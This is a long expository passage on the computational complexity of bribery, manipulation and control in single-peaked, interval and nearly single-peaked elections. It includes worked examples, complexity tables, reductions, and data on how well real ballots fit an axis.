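Four shifts are enough for a tie. With w = 4, d finishes with 17 points, so c has a surplus of 1 and d must pass c once. That takes two shifts, and the other two can go anywhere the axis allows. Three shifts are not enough, because d would finish with 16 points and have to pass c twice, which takes four shifts.

The method can fail if voters charge different prices, even if each voter charges the same amount for every shift. On the axis a, b, c, p, d, suppose that p must gain two points and pass b at least once. Three voters are cheap enough to bribe:

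| Ranking | Price per shift |
|---|---|
| c > b > a > p > d | 98 |
| c > b > p > a > d | 100 |
| d > p > c > b > a | 97 |

The cheapest way to pass b is to pay the second voter 100 for one shift. The cheapest remaining point comes from the third voter and brings the total to 197. But two shifts by the first voter pass both a and b for 196. The 2020 paper leaves open whether a different polynomial-time algorithm can handle arbitrary prices.

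Shift bribery under Borda is easy with any prices when the election is single-crossing, meaning that the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. It stays easy if the rankings must also be single-peaked. Elections in which voters rank candidates by distance on a line are both single-crossing and single-peaked.

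### Rankings combined with approvals

Under some rules, voters rank the candidates and state how many they approve, counting from the top. In support bribery, the briber pays voters to approve more or fewer candidates without changing their rankings. To add a candidate p to a voter's approval set, the briber must also add everyone the voter ranks above p. If the rankings are single-peaked, every approval set is contiguous before and after the bribery.

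Even so, Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind (2015), in *Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules*, prove that support bribery is NP-hard for single-peaked voters under three such rules, including the one that elects the candidate with the most approvals. The result holds even when every approval added or removed costs 1. In the hard elections, as in the exact-cover reduction for approval bribery, it is NP-hard to decide whether the budget B is enough, although B + 1 always is.

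## When keeping ballots contiguous makes bribery harder

Requiring all ballots to fit an axis narrows the range of elections an attacker can face. This cannot make the attacker's problem harder, because an algorithm that works for every election also works for these. But the requirement also restricts the ballots the attacker may write. If it rules out the one easy way to win, the attacker has to search among the remaining options, and that search may be computationally hard.

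In a complexity reversal, an attack is easy to compute against arbitrary ballots but hard when all ballots must fit an axis. Reversals occur when the briber pays for changes to parts of a ballot, and when voters may leave some candidates unranked. They cannot occur when an organiser adds or removes voters or candidates, because the organiser writes no ballots. They also don't occur when the briber pays for whole approval ballots, since bribed voters approve only p and that ballot fits every axis.

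### An artificial rule and a conjecture

To show that a reversal is possible, Faliszewski and colleagues built an approval rule. With three or more candidates, every candidate wins if the ballots do not fit an axis. If the ballots do fit one, the rule treats the alphabetically first candidate's name as a logical formula, such as "x and not y". Every candidate then wins if at least one voter approves nobody and some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Otherwise nobody wins.

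If a coalition of three voters may cast any ballots, it can easily manipulate this rule with the ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. No axis makes all three contiguous, so every candidate wins, including p. If the coalition's ballots must be contiguous on the axis, it cannot do this, and p can win only if the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete to decide.

This is a weak example of a reversal because, when the ballots fit an axis, even working out who has won can be hard, so the coalition's difficulty has little to do with choosing its ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues call the rule "highly unnatural", and they conjectured that no existing, natural election system would behave this way. They were writing about manipulation and control, but the clearest reversals since then concern bribery.

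### Buying single approvals in a committee election

As mentioned earlier, approval bribery is easy if the briber pays for each approval added or removed, because changing one candidate's approvals doesn't affect the others. If ballots must stay contiguous, it can affect them. Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election*. In their elections, the k candidates with the most approvals form a committee, and the briber wants p to be on it. A tie for the last seat is enough, so the bribery succeeds if at most k − 1 rivals finish with more approvals than p.

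The briber may add, delete or swap approvals, where a swap moves an approval from one candidate to another on the same ballot. Each problem allows only one of these operations. Either every change costs 1, or each has its own price, which may depend on the voter and the candidates. The ballots must fit the same given axis before and after the bribery.

The paper's main example is a hotel that plans to hire extra staff for its k busiest days next month. The days are the candidates and the bookings are the ballots. Some guests will extend their stay, leave early or change their dates, and the price of each change reflects how likely it is. The managers can solve the bribery problem for each day to see which days could most easily end up among the k busiest.

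Kusek and colleagues also consider voter-interval elections, in which the voters can be lined up so that each candidate's supporters are contiguous. The ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} fit no axis, but they form a voter-interval election in any order. The ballots {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, b, c} fit every axis but do not form a voter-interval election, because the voter who approves all three candidates would have to stand next to each of the other three voters. The consecutive-ones test can find a suitable order of the voters if the rows and columns of the table are swapped. In the paper's example, the voters are days and the candidates are excavation sites, each of which archaeologists book for an unbroken run of days.

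In the table below, "hard" means NP-complete, and the results for arbitrary ballots come from a 2017 paper by Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon.

| Operation | Prices | Arbitrary ballots | Candidate-interval | Voter-interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding approvals | all 1 | easy | easy | easy |
| Adding approvals | individual | easy | easy | easy |
| Deleting approvals | all 1 | easy | open | easy |
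| Deleting approvals | individual | easy | hard | easy |
| Swapping approvals, only to p | all 1 | easy | easy | easy |
| Swapping approvals, only to p | individual | hard | easy | easy |
| Swapping approvals, to anyone | all 1 | easy | hard | open |
| Swapping approvals, to anyone | individual | hard | hard | hard |

The column for candidate-interval elections has two reversals: deletions with individual prices and free choice of swaps at a price of 1. A third appears when the committee has only one seat. In that case, the algorithm in *Nonuniform Bribery* makes swaps with individual prices easy for arbitrary ballots, but they are still hard for voter-interval elections.

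Nobody appears to have settled the two open entries. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) discuss the 2022 results in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* but report no answer for either entry. They study how many single approvals must change before the set of winning committees changes. With arbitrary ballots, this number is easy to compute under approval voting, whether the changes are additions, deletions or swaps.

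### Adding approvals

With arbitrary ballots, the briber pays the cheapest voters to add p to their ballots. In a voter-interval election, p's supporters form a block that can grow only at its two ends, so the briber tries every way of dividing the new supporters between them.

In a candidate-interval election, a voter who adds p must also approve everyone between p and their current approval set. On the axis p, c, d, a voter who approves only d must also approve c to add p. This gives p and c one more approval each, so p gains on d but not on c.

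Suppose two voters approve only p, three approve only c, and four approve only d. A {c} voter charges 5 to add p. A {d} voter charges 1 for each added approval, so extending a {d} ballot to p costs 2.

| Ballots extended to p | Cost | p | c | d | Rivals ahead of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| One {d} | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Two {d} | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| One {c} | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
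| One {c} and one {d} | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The cheapest way to get p onto a committee of two costs 4, and the cheapest way to make p tie for a single seat costs 7. Without the contiguity requirement, voters who approve only d could add p alone, and the costs would fall to 1 and 2.

Kusek and colleagues find the cheapest plan by dynamic programming. Adding approvals to a ballot that already contains p, or extending a ballot only partway towards p, doesn't help p. The algorithm tries every combination of four numbers: how many ballots to extend on each side of p, and how many rivals on each side may finish ahead of p, up to k − 1 rivals in total. Each combination fixes p's final score, so the algorithm can handle the two sides separately.

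Call the rivals on the right r₁, r₂ and so on, starting next to p. Group i consists of the voters whose approval set lies to the right of p and begins at rᵢ. Let q be p's current score plus the number of ballots extended on the left. Let f(i, e, t) be the lowest cost of extending exactly e ballots from groups 1 to i so that at most t of the rivals r₁ to rᵢ have more than q + e approvals. Then

f(i, e, t) = the minimum of cost(i, e′) + f(i − 1, e − e′, t − χ) over all e′ from 0 to e.

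Here cost(i, e′) is the lowest price of extending e′ ballots from group i, and χ is 1 if rᵢ currently has more than q + e approvals and 0 otherwise.

The recurrence works because extending a ballot from groups 1 to i never gives rᵢ a new approval. Whether rᵢ is ahead of p therefore depends only on how many ballots are extended, not on which ones. Extending a ballot from group i gives one approval to p and one to each rival between p and rᵢ. This leaves the gap between p and each of those inner rivals unchanged, so the algorithm can ignore these ballots when it processes them. In the example, f(2, 2, 1) = 4 and f(2, 2, 0) = 7, which are the two costs above.

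### Deleting approvals

If ballots are arbitrary, the briber can work out separately the cost of lowering each stronger rival to p's score. The briber leaves the k − 1 most expensive of them alone and pays to lower the rest. The same method works for voter-interval elections, except that the briber must delete each rival's approvals from the ends of that rival's block of supporters.

When ballots must stay contiguous, the cost of deleting one rival can depend on which other rivals remain on the ballot. Suppose a voter approves {a, b, c, d} and charges the briber nothing to delete b or c, but 1 each to delete a or d. Without the contiguity requirement, the briber could delete only b and c, leaving {a, d}. The requirement rules out this ballot because it has a gap, so the briber must also pay 1 to delete a or d. The choice affects the scores of a and d, and many such choices together can encode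 an NP-complete problem.

The proof uses exact cover by 3-sets, which is still NP-complete when each element belongs to exactly three sets. In that case, 3t elements mean 3t sets, and a cover consists of t of them. Kusek and colleagues create one candidate for each set, one for each element, 2t dummy candidates, and a candidate p. On the axis, the dummies are between the set candidates and the element candidates, and p is outside all the long ballots described next.

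Each set has three voters, one for each of its elements, who approve the set, that element and everyone in between. As in the four-candidate ballot, deleting each end costs 1 and deleting the middle is free. Each set candidate, each dummy and p also has two voters who approve only that candidate, and the briber cannot afford to change their ballots. The budget is 9t, the number of long ballots, and the committee has t + 1 seats, so at most t rivals may finish ahead of p.

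Because of the dummies, the briber must choose an end on every long ballot. If even one voter kept both ends, and with them the whole middle, all 2t dummies would have at least three approvals against p's two. The briber must therefore spend exactly 1 on each long ballot.

The next table shows the scores for t = 2, elements 1 to 6, and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 6}, {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}. The briber chooses the first two sets as the cover, then deletes the element from the ballots of these sets' voters and the set from the other long ballots.

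| | Two sets in the cover | Four other sets | Six elements | Four dummies | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deleting the middles | 5 each | 5 each | 3 each | 2 each | 2 |
| After also deleting 18 ends | 5 each | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each | 2 |

Only two rivals remain ahead of p, who ties for the third seat.

Only an exact cover works. Suppose the briber brings x set candidates and y element candidates down to two approvals. Each of these sets costs 3 and each element at least 1, so 3x + y ≤ 9t. There are 6t set and element candidates, and at most t may stay ahead of p, so x + y ≥ 5t. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives x ≤ 2t. There are only 3t elements, so y ≤ 3t, and therefore x = 2t and y = 3t.

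Every element has therefore lost an approval from some long ballot. The voter who cast that ballot still approves the set at its other end, so that set still has at least three approvals. Only t sets have that many, and together they contain all 3t elements, so they form an exact cover.

This proof relies on deletion prices of 0, 1 and more than the whole budget. If every deletion costs 1, deleting the middle of a long ballot is no longer free, and the reduction fails. Kusek and colleagues leave this case open and expect it to be quite challenging.

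### Swapping approvals

When every swap must move an approval to p, contiguity removes choices that make the problem hard. On the axis a, b, p, c, d, e, a voter who approves {c, d, e} can give up only e in exchange for p, because giving up c or d would leave a gap. A voter who approves a single candidate can switch to p, but a voter who approves several candidates, none of them next to p, cannot make a swap. Each voter therefore has at most one swap available, so the briber never has to decide which rival should lose that voter's approval.

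The algorithm tries every possible final score for p. For each score, it computes the cheapest way to bring each higher-scoring rival down to it, skips the k − 1 most expensive rivals and makes the swaps for the others. If p still has too few approvals, it adds the cheapest remaining swaps. In voter-interval elections, the corresponding algorithm searches for the cheapest way to extend p's block of supporters outwards.

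If swaps can move an approval to any candidate, contiguity makes bribery harder, not easier. The ballot {a, b, c, d} can shift one place to the right by exchanging a for e, or one place to the left by exchanging d for the candidate before a. One swap can therefore remove the approval of a or of d, but no small number of swaps can remove both and keep b and c. With arbitrary ballots, two swaps would be enough.

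Kusek and colleagues use this conflict to encode the independent set problem, which here asks whether a network whose nodes each have three links contains h nodes with no links between them. Each node becomes a candidate, and long rows of filler candidates separate the nodes on the axis. For each link, one voter approves the two nodes that the link joins and everyone between them. Other voters bring every node candidate's score to exactly 3 above p's. The fillers have so many approvals that they always get seats, and p is too far from everyone else for the briber to raise p's score.

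To get p onto the committee, the briber has to lower the scores of h node candidates by 3 each with a budget of 3h. The only way is to slide all three link voters away from each chosen node. If a link joined two chosen nodes, its voter would have to slide away from both at once. The bribery therefore succeeds exactly when the network has h nodes with no links between them. Unlike the result for deletions, this one doesn't depend on unusual prices.

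Counting swaps can give odd costs, however. Moving a ballot's approvals from the third through fifth candidates to the eighth through tenth takes three swaps, although the block moves five places. The proof also works if sliding a block costs 1 for every place it moves.

In voter-interval elections, the hard part is choosing which runs of voters to bribe. Suppose a leading rival d must lose many approvals, and three consecutive voters can be bribed to move their approval from d to another candidate s. The first voter charges 1 and the other two charge nothing. With arbitrary ballots, the briber could move only the two free approvals. But here s's supporters must be contiguous, so if s already has a supporter just before the first voter, the briber must pay the first voter to reach the other two. The proof sets a budget that is sufficient only if every payment gains all three approvals, so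 the chosen triples must again form an exact cover.

Kusek and colleagues found that when ballots must be contiguous and each added approval has its own price, getting a candidate onto the committee is easy, but keeping one off by adding approvals for others is NP-complete. Usually, keeping a candidate off is no harder than getting one on. Their proof relies on a trick they call unappealing, in which voters initially approve nobody and have prices that let them choose among four candidates who may be far apart on the axis.

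### When contiguity is a fact and when it is an assumption

A hotel guest who books Monday to Thursday cannot drop Tuesday and Wednesday and keep the other two nights as one booking. A guest who extends a stay from Thursday to Saturday must also stay on Friday. The managers therefore need an algorithm that keeps every ballot contiguous, and the difficulty of priced deletion is a real obstacle for them.

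A voter can easily approve a and d but not b and c. If officials count such a ballot, a briber can use the simple algorithm for arbitrary ballots, and the hardness result offers no protection. Requiring contiguity makes sense if officials would reject non-contiguous ballots, or if a briber fears that such ballots would attract attention. It also makes sense when the cost of bribery is only a measure of how close a candidate came to winning, and the analyst wants to consider only changes of opinion that fit the axis.

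The simple algorithm ignores contiguity, but it can still be useful when ballots must stay contiguous. Dropping the requirement gives the briber more options, so it can't raise the lowest cost. If the cheapest unrestricted plan is over budget, so is every contiguous plan. If the cheapest unrestricted plan leaves every ballot contiguous, it is also the cheapest contiguous plan.

### Rankings that list only the top candidates

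Reversals can also occur when voters rank only their favourites. In *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, Menon and Larson use the looser definition of single-peakedness mentioned earlier, where each voter gives a single-peaked ranking of the candidates in one stretch of the axis and leaves the rest tied for last.

The paper compares short rankings with complete ones when both are single-peaked. It also compares single-peaked ballots with arbitrary ones when both may be short, and only this second comparison can reveal a complexity reversal. The table shows the results for manipulation by weighted coalitions with three candidates.

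| Rule | Complete and single-peaked | Short rankings allowed, single-peaked | Short rankings allowed, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, rounding up | easy | easy | easy |
| Borda, rounding down | easy | hard | hard |
| Borda, averaging | easy | hard | hard |
| Veto with elimination | easy | hard | easy |

The three versions of Borda differ in how they treat a ballot that lists only p. Rounding up gives p the usual 2 points and the others none. Rounding down gives p only 1 point, so coalition members must list a rival to give p the full 2 points. Averaging gives p 2 points and splits the remaining point evenly between the two rivals. With rounding up, the coalition does best under any scoring rule by listing p alone, as in approval voting. This makes manipulation easy even for rules such as (3, 1, 0), for which it is hard with complete single-peaked rankings.

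*Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2015) had already found that allowing ties for last place can make three-candidate Borda hard for single-peaked voters. Like the results for rounding down and averaging, this result shows the effect of allowing ties, not that single-peakedness makes anything harder.

Under veto with elimination, requiring single-peaked ballots can make manipulation harder. In each round, a candidate gets a point from every ballot that lists them anywhere but last, and the candidate with the fewest points is eliminated. A ballot is ignored once all the candidates on it have been eliminated. With three candidates and short rankings, a coalition that may cast any ballots can quickly work out how to make p the sole winner, but the problem is NP-complete if the ballots must be single-peaked.

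The proof by Menon and Larson uses elections like the following one, on the axis a, b, p. The voters outside the coalition have these weights:

| Ballot | b > p > a | b > a > p | a > b > p | a only | p only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This gives a 10 points, b 16 and p 11. A coalition of weight 14 wants p to be the sole winner. If a is eliminated first, p can at best tie with b, so the coalition needs b to be eliminated first. If any ballot is allowed, every member can vote p > a > b. That raises a to 24 and p to 25, which eliminates b and lets p beat a in the second round.

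This ballot is not single-peaked, because it puts the middle candidate last. No single-peaked ballot gives points to both a and p, and any point for b makes b harder to eliminate. Some members therefore have to support a alone while others support p alone. The table shows what happens with two coalitions, assuming that a is eliminated if a and b tie for last place.

| Coalition weights | Weight for a | Weight for p | a | b | p | Winner |
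|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 and 2 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 16 | 18 | p |
| 6, 5 and 3 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 17 | a |
| 6, 5 and 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 19 | b |

The coalition succeeds only if it can split its weight equally, which is again the NP-complete number-splitting problem. Under single-peaked preferences, the coalition cannot cast the one ballot that would make the split unnecessary.

Menon and Larson present this as a counterexample to the conjecture by Faliszewski and colleagues, but acknowledge that the conjecture appeared in a paper about complete rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replied a year later that the reversal depends on a nonstandard definition of single-peakedness. Under Black's definition, a voter's preference must strictly decrease on each side of the peak, so two candidates can tie only if they are on opposite sides of it. If the axis is a, b, p and a voter lists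 only a, then b and p are tied on the same side, which Black's definition forbids. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that single-peakedness does not make the rule harder to manipulate under Black's definition, or when voters may also have several tied favourites next to each other on the axis.

The conjecture therefore survives for veto with elimination under Black's definition. The looser definition still naturally describes voters who distinguish between nearby candidates and regard all distant ones as equally bad.

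Some bribery problems are also harder with short rankings than with complete single-peaked rankings. Menon and Larson prove this for three candidates and weighted voters without prices, under Borda with rounding down or averaging, veto with elimination, and Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. With complete rankings, Baldwin's rule elects weak Condorcet winners, so the briber only has to move the median. With short rankings, there may be no weak Condorcet winner. Suppose the candidates lie on the axis a, b, c, d, e and five voters cast the ballots a > b > c, b > c, c > d, d > e and e > d. Every candidate then loses a pairwise contest, because d beats a and b, b beats c, and c beats d and e.

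### Copying ballots that others have cast

An attacker can also avoid suspicion by using only ballots that somebody has already cast. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation*, call this conformant manipulation or conformant bribery. The same model also covers voters who persuade others to vote exactly as they do. If the original ballots fit an axis, the ballots after such an attack fit it too, but the restriction is much stronger than single-peakedness. In the seven-voter example from the first section, 16 rankings fit the axis, but a conformant attacker may use only the three in the table.

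This restriction can make manipulation harder. Under 4-approval, where each voter approves exactly four candidates, ordinary manipulation by unweighted voters is easy because each coalition member can approve p and the coalition can give the other three approvals to weak candidates. But conformant manipulation is NP-complete. In the proof, the only ballots that contain p also contain three strong rivals, each of whom can gain at most one approval without overtaking p. A coalition of t members must therefore find t of these ballots that share no rival, which is similar to finding an exact cover.

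Requiring manipulators to copy existing ballots can also make manipulation easier. Under Borda, manipulation by two voters is NP-complete when they can submit any ranking, because there are an enormous number of rankings to choose from. A conformant pair can try every combination of existing ballots. With 1,000 other voters, there are at most about 500,000 combinations, and the same method works for any fixed number of manipulators.

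Bribery behaves similarly. Conformant bribery is harder than ordinary bribery under 3-veto, but easier under Borda if the briber can change only two ballots.

The conformant model would also change approval bribery with interval ballots. The sweep in the earlier section relies on bribed voters approving p alone, but a conformant briber can use that ballot only if somebody has already cast it. In the seven-voter example, nobody approves only c, so a conformant briber who supports c would have to use {b, c, d}, which also helps rivals b and d. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra studied ranked ballots without an axis and suggest conformant attacks on single-peaked electorates for future work.

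## When some ballots are not contiguous

A single voter can prevent an election from having an axis that fits every ranking. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, give an example in which many voters rank a > b > c > d and many others rank d > c > b > a. Only the axis a, b, c, d and its reverse fit these rankings. If one more voter ranks a > b > d > c, no axis fits, although this ranking is only one swap away from a > b > c > d.

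In their 2011 paper on nearly single-peaked electorates, Faliszewski and colleagues studied elections in which some voters, whom they call mavericks, cast ballots that do not fit a known axis. Under approval voting, bribery and control by adding or deleting voters can still be solved in polynomial time as long as the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

### Trying every choice of mavericks

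When there are few mavericks, a briber can try bribing every subset of them. For each subset, the briber has those mavericks approve only p, leaves the others alone, and uses the sweep to spend the remaining bribes on voters with interval ballots. The unbribed mavericks' approvals still count towards the scores, but the exchange argument still works because the sweep only compares interval ballots with each other. If a successful plan exists, one of the subsets is exactly the set of mavericks it bribes, and the sweep finds suitable voters for the remaining bribes.

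Suppose that 16 voters face the axis p, a, b, c. Four approve only a, four only b, four only c and one only p. The other three approve {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, respectively. The {a, c} voter is a maverick, and no other axis would make all three pairs contiguous. The briber may bribe three voters.

| | p | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals before any bribes | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Surplus when k = 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
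| Approvals after bribing the maverick | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Approvals after also bribing {b, c} and {a, b} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the briber leaves the maverick alone, the sweep needs four bribes, one more than allowed. If the briber bribes the maverick first, two more bribes produce a four-way tie.

The same method works for negative and strongly negative bribery. The briber never has to create new mavericks, because the best new ballots fit every axis. When the organiser can delete voters, they try every set of mavericks to delete and treat the remaining mavericks as undeletable.

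For the problem of adding voters, the number of mavericks has to be limited only among the unregistered voters. A registered maverick's ballot affects only the scores, so the algorithm can replace it with separate ballots that each approve one candidate. For example, {a, c} becomes {a} and {c}, which are both intervals.

With 10 mavericks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices to try, and with 40 there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that runs the sweep 100,000 times a second would need about a hundredth of a second for 10 mavericks and more than four months for 40.

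Each additional maverick doubles the work, so the theorem allows the number of mavericks to grow only logarithmically. With 10,000 voters and 20 candidates, the table of ballots has 200,000 entries, and the number of runs stays below that for up to 17 mavericks, or fewer than one voter in 500. Doubling the number of voters would allow only one more maverick.

The briber can sometimes skip many of these runs. In ordinary bribery, the briber can ignore mavericks who already approve p. Mavericks with identical ballots are also interchangeable, so the briber only has to choose how many of each group to bribe. If 40 mavericks cast four different ballots, with ten voters for each, there are only 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations.

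The problem of adding or deleting candidates under plurality becomes hard with fewer mavericks. The algorithm by Faliszewski and colleagues tries every combination of candidates the mavericks might end up voting for, so it runs in polynomial time only if the number of mavericks is fixed. Ten mavericks and 20 candidates already give about 10¹³ combinations. If the number of mavericks can grow as fast as some root of the input size, even the hundredth root, the problem is NP-complete.

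### When one maverick is too many

A single maverick can turn manipulation by a weighted coalition from an easy problem into a hard one. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that, with one maverick, the problem is NP-complete for every three-candidate scoring rule that gives second place more points than last place. These rules include Borda and veto, for which the problem is easy when all voters are single-peaked.

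Suppose the axis is a, p, b. Under veto, a single maverick of weight K who ranks p last brings back the number-splitting problem for a coalition of weight 2K. Under Borda, let a maverick of weight 6K rank a > b > p and a voter of weight 3K rank b > p > a. Then a and b have 12K points each and p has 3K. A coalition of weight 6K can raise p to 15K by ranking p first, but its second places add 6K points in total to a and b, so p avoids losing only if a and b gain exactly 3K each.

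These mavericks hold a third of the total weight in the veto example and 40% in the Borda example, so the theorem does not show that a maverick with an ordinary share of the vote would cause the same difficulty.

Under veto, manipulation with m candidates and up to k mavericks is easy exactly when m is at least k + 3, so having more candidates allows for more mavericks. With two mavericks, for example, the problem is hard for four candidates and easy for five. Voters who fit the axis can veto only the two candidates at its ends, so only mavericks can veto the other m − 2. If there are fewer than m − 2 mavericks, at least one candidate receives no vetoes, and p can win or tie only if nobody outside the coalition vetoes p. With m − 2 or more mavericks, every candidate may receive vetoes, and the coalition may again have to split its weight equally between the two ends.

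Mavericks can also manipulate median voting. Suppose 1,000 voters favour a, at the left end of the axis, one favours c in the middle, and 1,000 favour e at the right end. Candidate c is the median. If one of e's supporters is a maverick whose second choice is a, this voter can make a win by naming a instead of e.

### Other measures of nearness

The number of mavericks does not measure how far each ballot is from fitting the axis. Erdélyi and colleagues compare several other measures, using an example with 202 voters. Of these, 100 rank a > b > c > d > e, 100 rank the candidates in the opposite order, one ranks a > b > c > e > d, and one ranks e > d > c > a > b. The table gives this election's distance from single-peakedness under six measures. The last column, based on Elkind and colleagues, shows how hard each measure is to compute when the axis is unknown.

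| What has to change | Distance in the example | Difficulty of computing it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters deleted | 2 | NP-complete |
| Candidates deleted from the election | 2 | polynomial time |
| Candidates deleted from any one ranking, at most | 1 | NP-complete |
| Swaps of neighbours in all rankings together | 2 | NP-complete |
| Swaps of neighbours in any one ranking, at most | 1 | NP-complete |
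| Extra axes, so that each ranking fits at least one | 1 | polynomial time for one extra axis, NP-complete for any larger fixed number |

All of these are easy to compute for a given axis.

The proof that deleting voters is hard uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Each node becomes a voter and each link becomes three candidates. A link's two voters rank its three candidates differently from each other and from all the remaining voters. Each of these three rankings puts a different candidate last, so no axis fits them all. The smallest fix is to delete one of the link's two voters, so deleting the fewest voters amounts to choosing the fewest nodes that touch every link. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an axis with at most twice the minimum number of mavericks.

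An attack may be easy under one definition of "nearly single-peaked" and hard under another. If each ranking is at most a fixed number s of swaps away from fitting the axis, control by adding or deleting candidates under plurality is still easy, because a candidate's score depends only on the s + 1 nearest running candidates on each side. But the problem is NP-complete if each voter may put any one candidate first, perhaps for personal charm, and only the rest of the ranking has to fit, because plurality counts only first places and these need not follow the axis.

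### Finding the best axis for approval ballots

Finding the axis with the fewest mavericks is also NP-complete for approval ballots. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (Delemazure, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with four others. Each gives a penalty to every ballot that does not fit an axis, then picks the axis with the lowest total penalty. The next table shows the penalties for three ballots on the axis a, b, c, d, e.

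| Cost of a ballot | {a, e} | {a, b, d, e} | {a, b, c, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it has a gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals to add or remove | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals to add | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps needed in the axis | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Triples with only the middle candidate missing | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first method suits an attacker who wants to use the algorithms above, because it minimises the number of mavericks. Delemazure and colleagues also prove that, for elections with at least six candidates, it is the only method of this general kind that has two desirable properties together. If voters change their ballots to fit the chosen axis better, the method still chooses that axis. And if a new candidate has exactly the same supporters as an existing one, the order of the others does not change.

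But the axis with the fewest mavericks may look odd to a political observer. For the 2017 French presidential election, this axis had a minor candidate at the far left, where none of the seven main polling institutes placed that candidate. It differed from the institutes' axes by an average of 7.7 swaps, compared with 3.7 for the axis from the method that counts triples.

The exact search is practical for small elections. Twelve candidates have about 240 million possible axes if we count an order and its reverse as one. Delemazure and colleagues merged identical ballots and abandoned an axis as soon as it proved a worse fit than the best one found so far. With these and similar shortcuts, the search never took more than an hour for up to 12 candidates. They also wrote the search for the fewest mavericks as an integer program, with one yes-or-no unknown for the order of each pair of candidates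 and one for whether each ballot fits the axis.

### How well real ballots fit

Delemazure and colleagues used data from online surveys that ran alongside the 2017 and 2022 French presidential elections. Participants tried several voting methods, including approval voting and ranking. The best axis fitted more than 60% of the approval ballots but less than 4% of the complete rankings. The participants were volunteers and leaned left, so the researchers weighted their answers to match the official results, but they warn that this does not remove all the bias.

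| Data | Candidates | Voters | Ballots that fit the best axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| French approval ballots, 2017 | 11 | 20,076 | over 60% |
| French approval ballots, 2022 | 12 | 1,379 | over 60% |
| French rankings, 2017 | 11 | 5,796 | under 4% |
| French rankings, 2022 | 12 | 412 | under 4% |
| Irish rankings from two constituencies, 2002 | 9 | over 10,000 each | 0.4% to 2.9% |

The Irish figures come from work by Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier in 2013.

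Approval ballots have fewer ways to break the pattern than rankings do. A ballot that approves one candidate fits any axis, but a ranking of 11 candidates can break the pattern even near the bottom, where the order may mean little to the voter. With 11 candidates, about 3% of all approval sets are intervals on a given axis, but only about one ranking in 39,000 is single-peaked on it. Both kinds of French ballot therefore fit an axis far more often than random ballots would.

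Elections in which every ranking fits a single axis are rare. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew 6,000 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters each from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. Only 1.3% were single-peaked. In half of the 6,000, making the remaining voters fit an axis would require deleting at least 23 of the 30. Few of these "voters" are people expressing preferences, since many are races or weekly charts, so the results are weak evidence about political electorates.

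Other collections give similar results. Boehmer and Schaar report that Mattei found single-peaked rankings in only 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections constructed from Netflix film ratings. A three-candidate election is single-peaked only if at least one candidate is nobody's last choice, which becomes unlikely when many people vote. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) reports no single-peaked elections in 25 suitable files from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, although 20 of those files contain figure skating results.

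Random models help explain why such elections are so rare. Suppose that ten voters each choose one of the 120 rankings of five candidates at random. A given axis fits all ten rankings with probability (16/120)¹⁰, and there are 60 axes, so the chance that at least one axis fits is less than one in nine million. For random approval sets, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6%, because half of all sets are intervals on a given axis. With 100 voters, this chance is negligible too.

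*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) shows that single-peaked elections are much more likely under models in which voters resemble each other. In the Pólya urn model, each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. In the Mallows model, where the likelihood is highest, rankings cluster around a central one. The real data follow the same pattern. Of the 79 single-peaked elections that Boehmer and Schaar found, 77 came from weekly boxing rankings, in which, on average, all voters agreed on the order of 89% of candidate pairs.

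Real elections have far more mavericks than the maverick algorithms can handle in practice. If 60% of the 20,076 French approval ballots from 2017 fit the best axis, about 8,000 do not. In an election of that size, just 17 mavericks already require more than 100,000 runs of the sweep.

### Bribery with thousands of mavericks

In ordinary bribery, only ballots that omit p matter, and they only have to be contiguous among the rivals with a positive surplus. If b lies between a and c on the axis but has no surplus, a voter who approves a and c but not b causes no difficulty, because the covering program needs no constraint for b. The briber can therefore remove the rivals without a surplus, then check whether some axis makes the ballots that omit p contiguous among the rivals that remain. If only one or two remain, any axis works.

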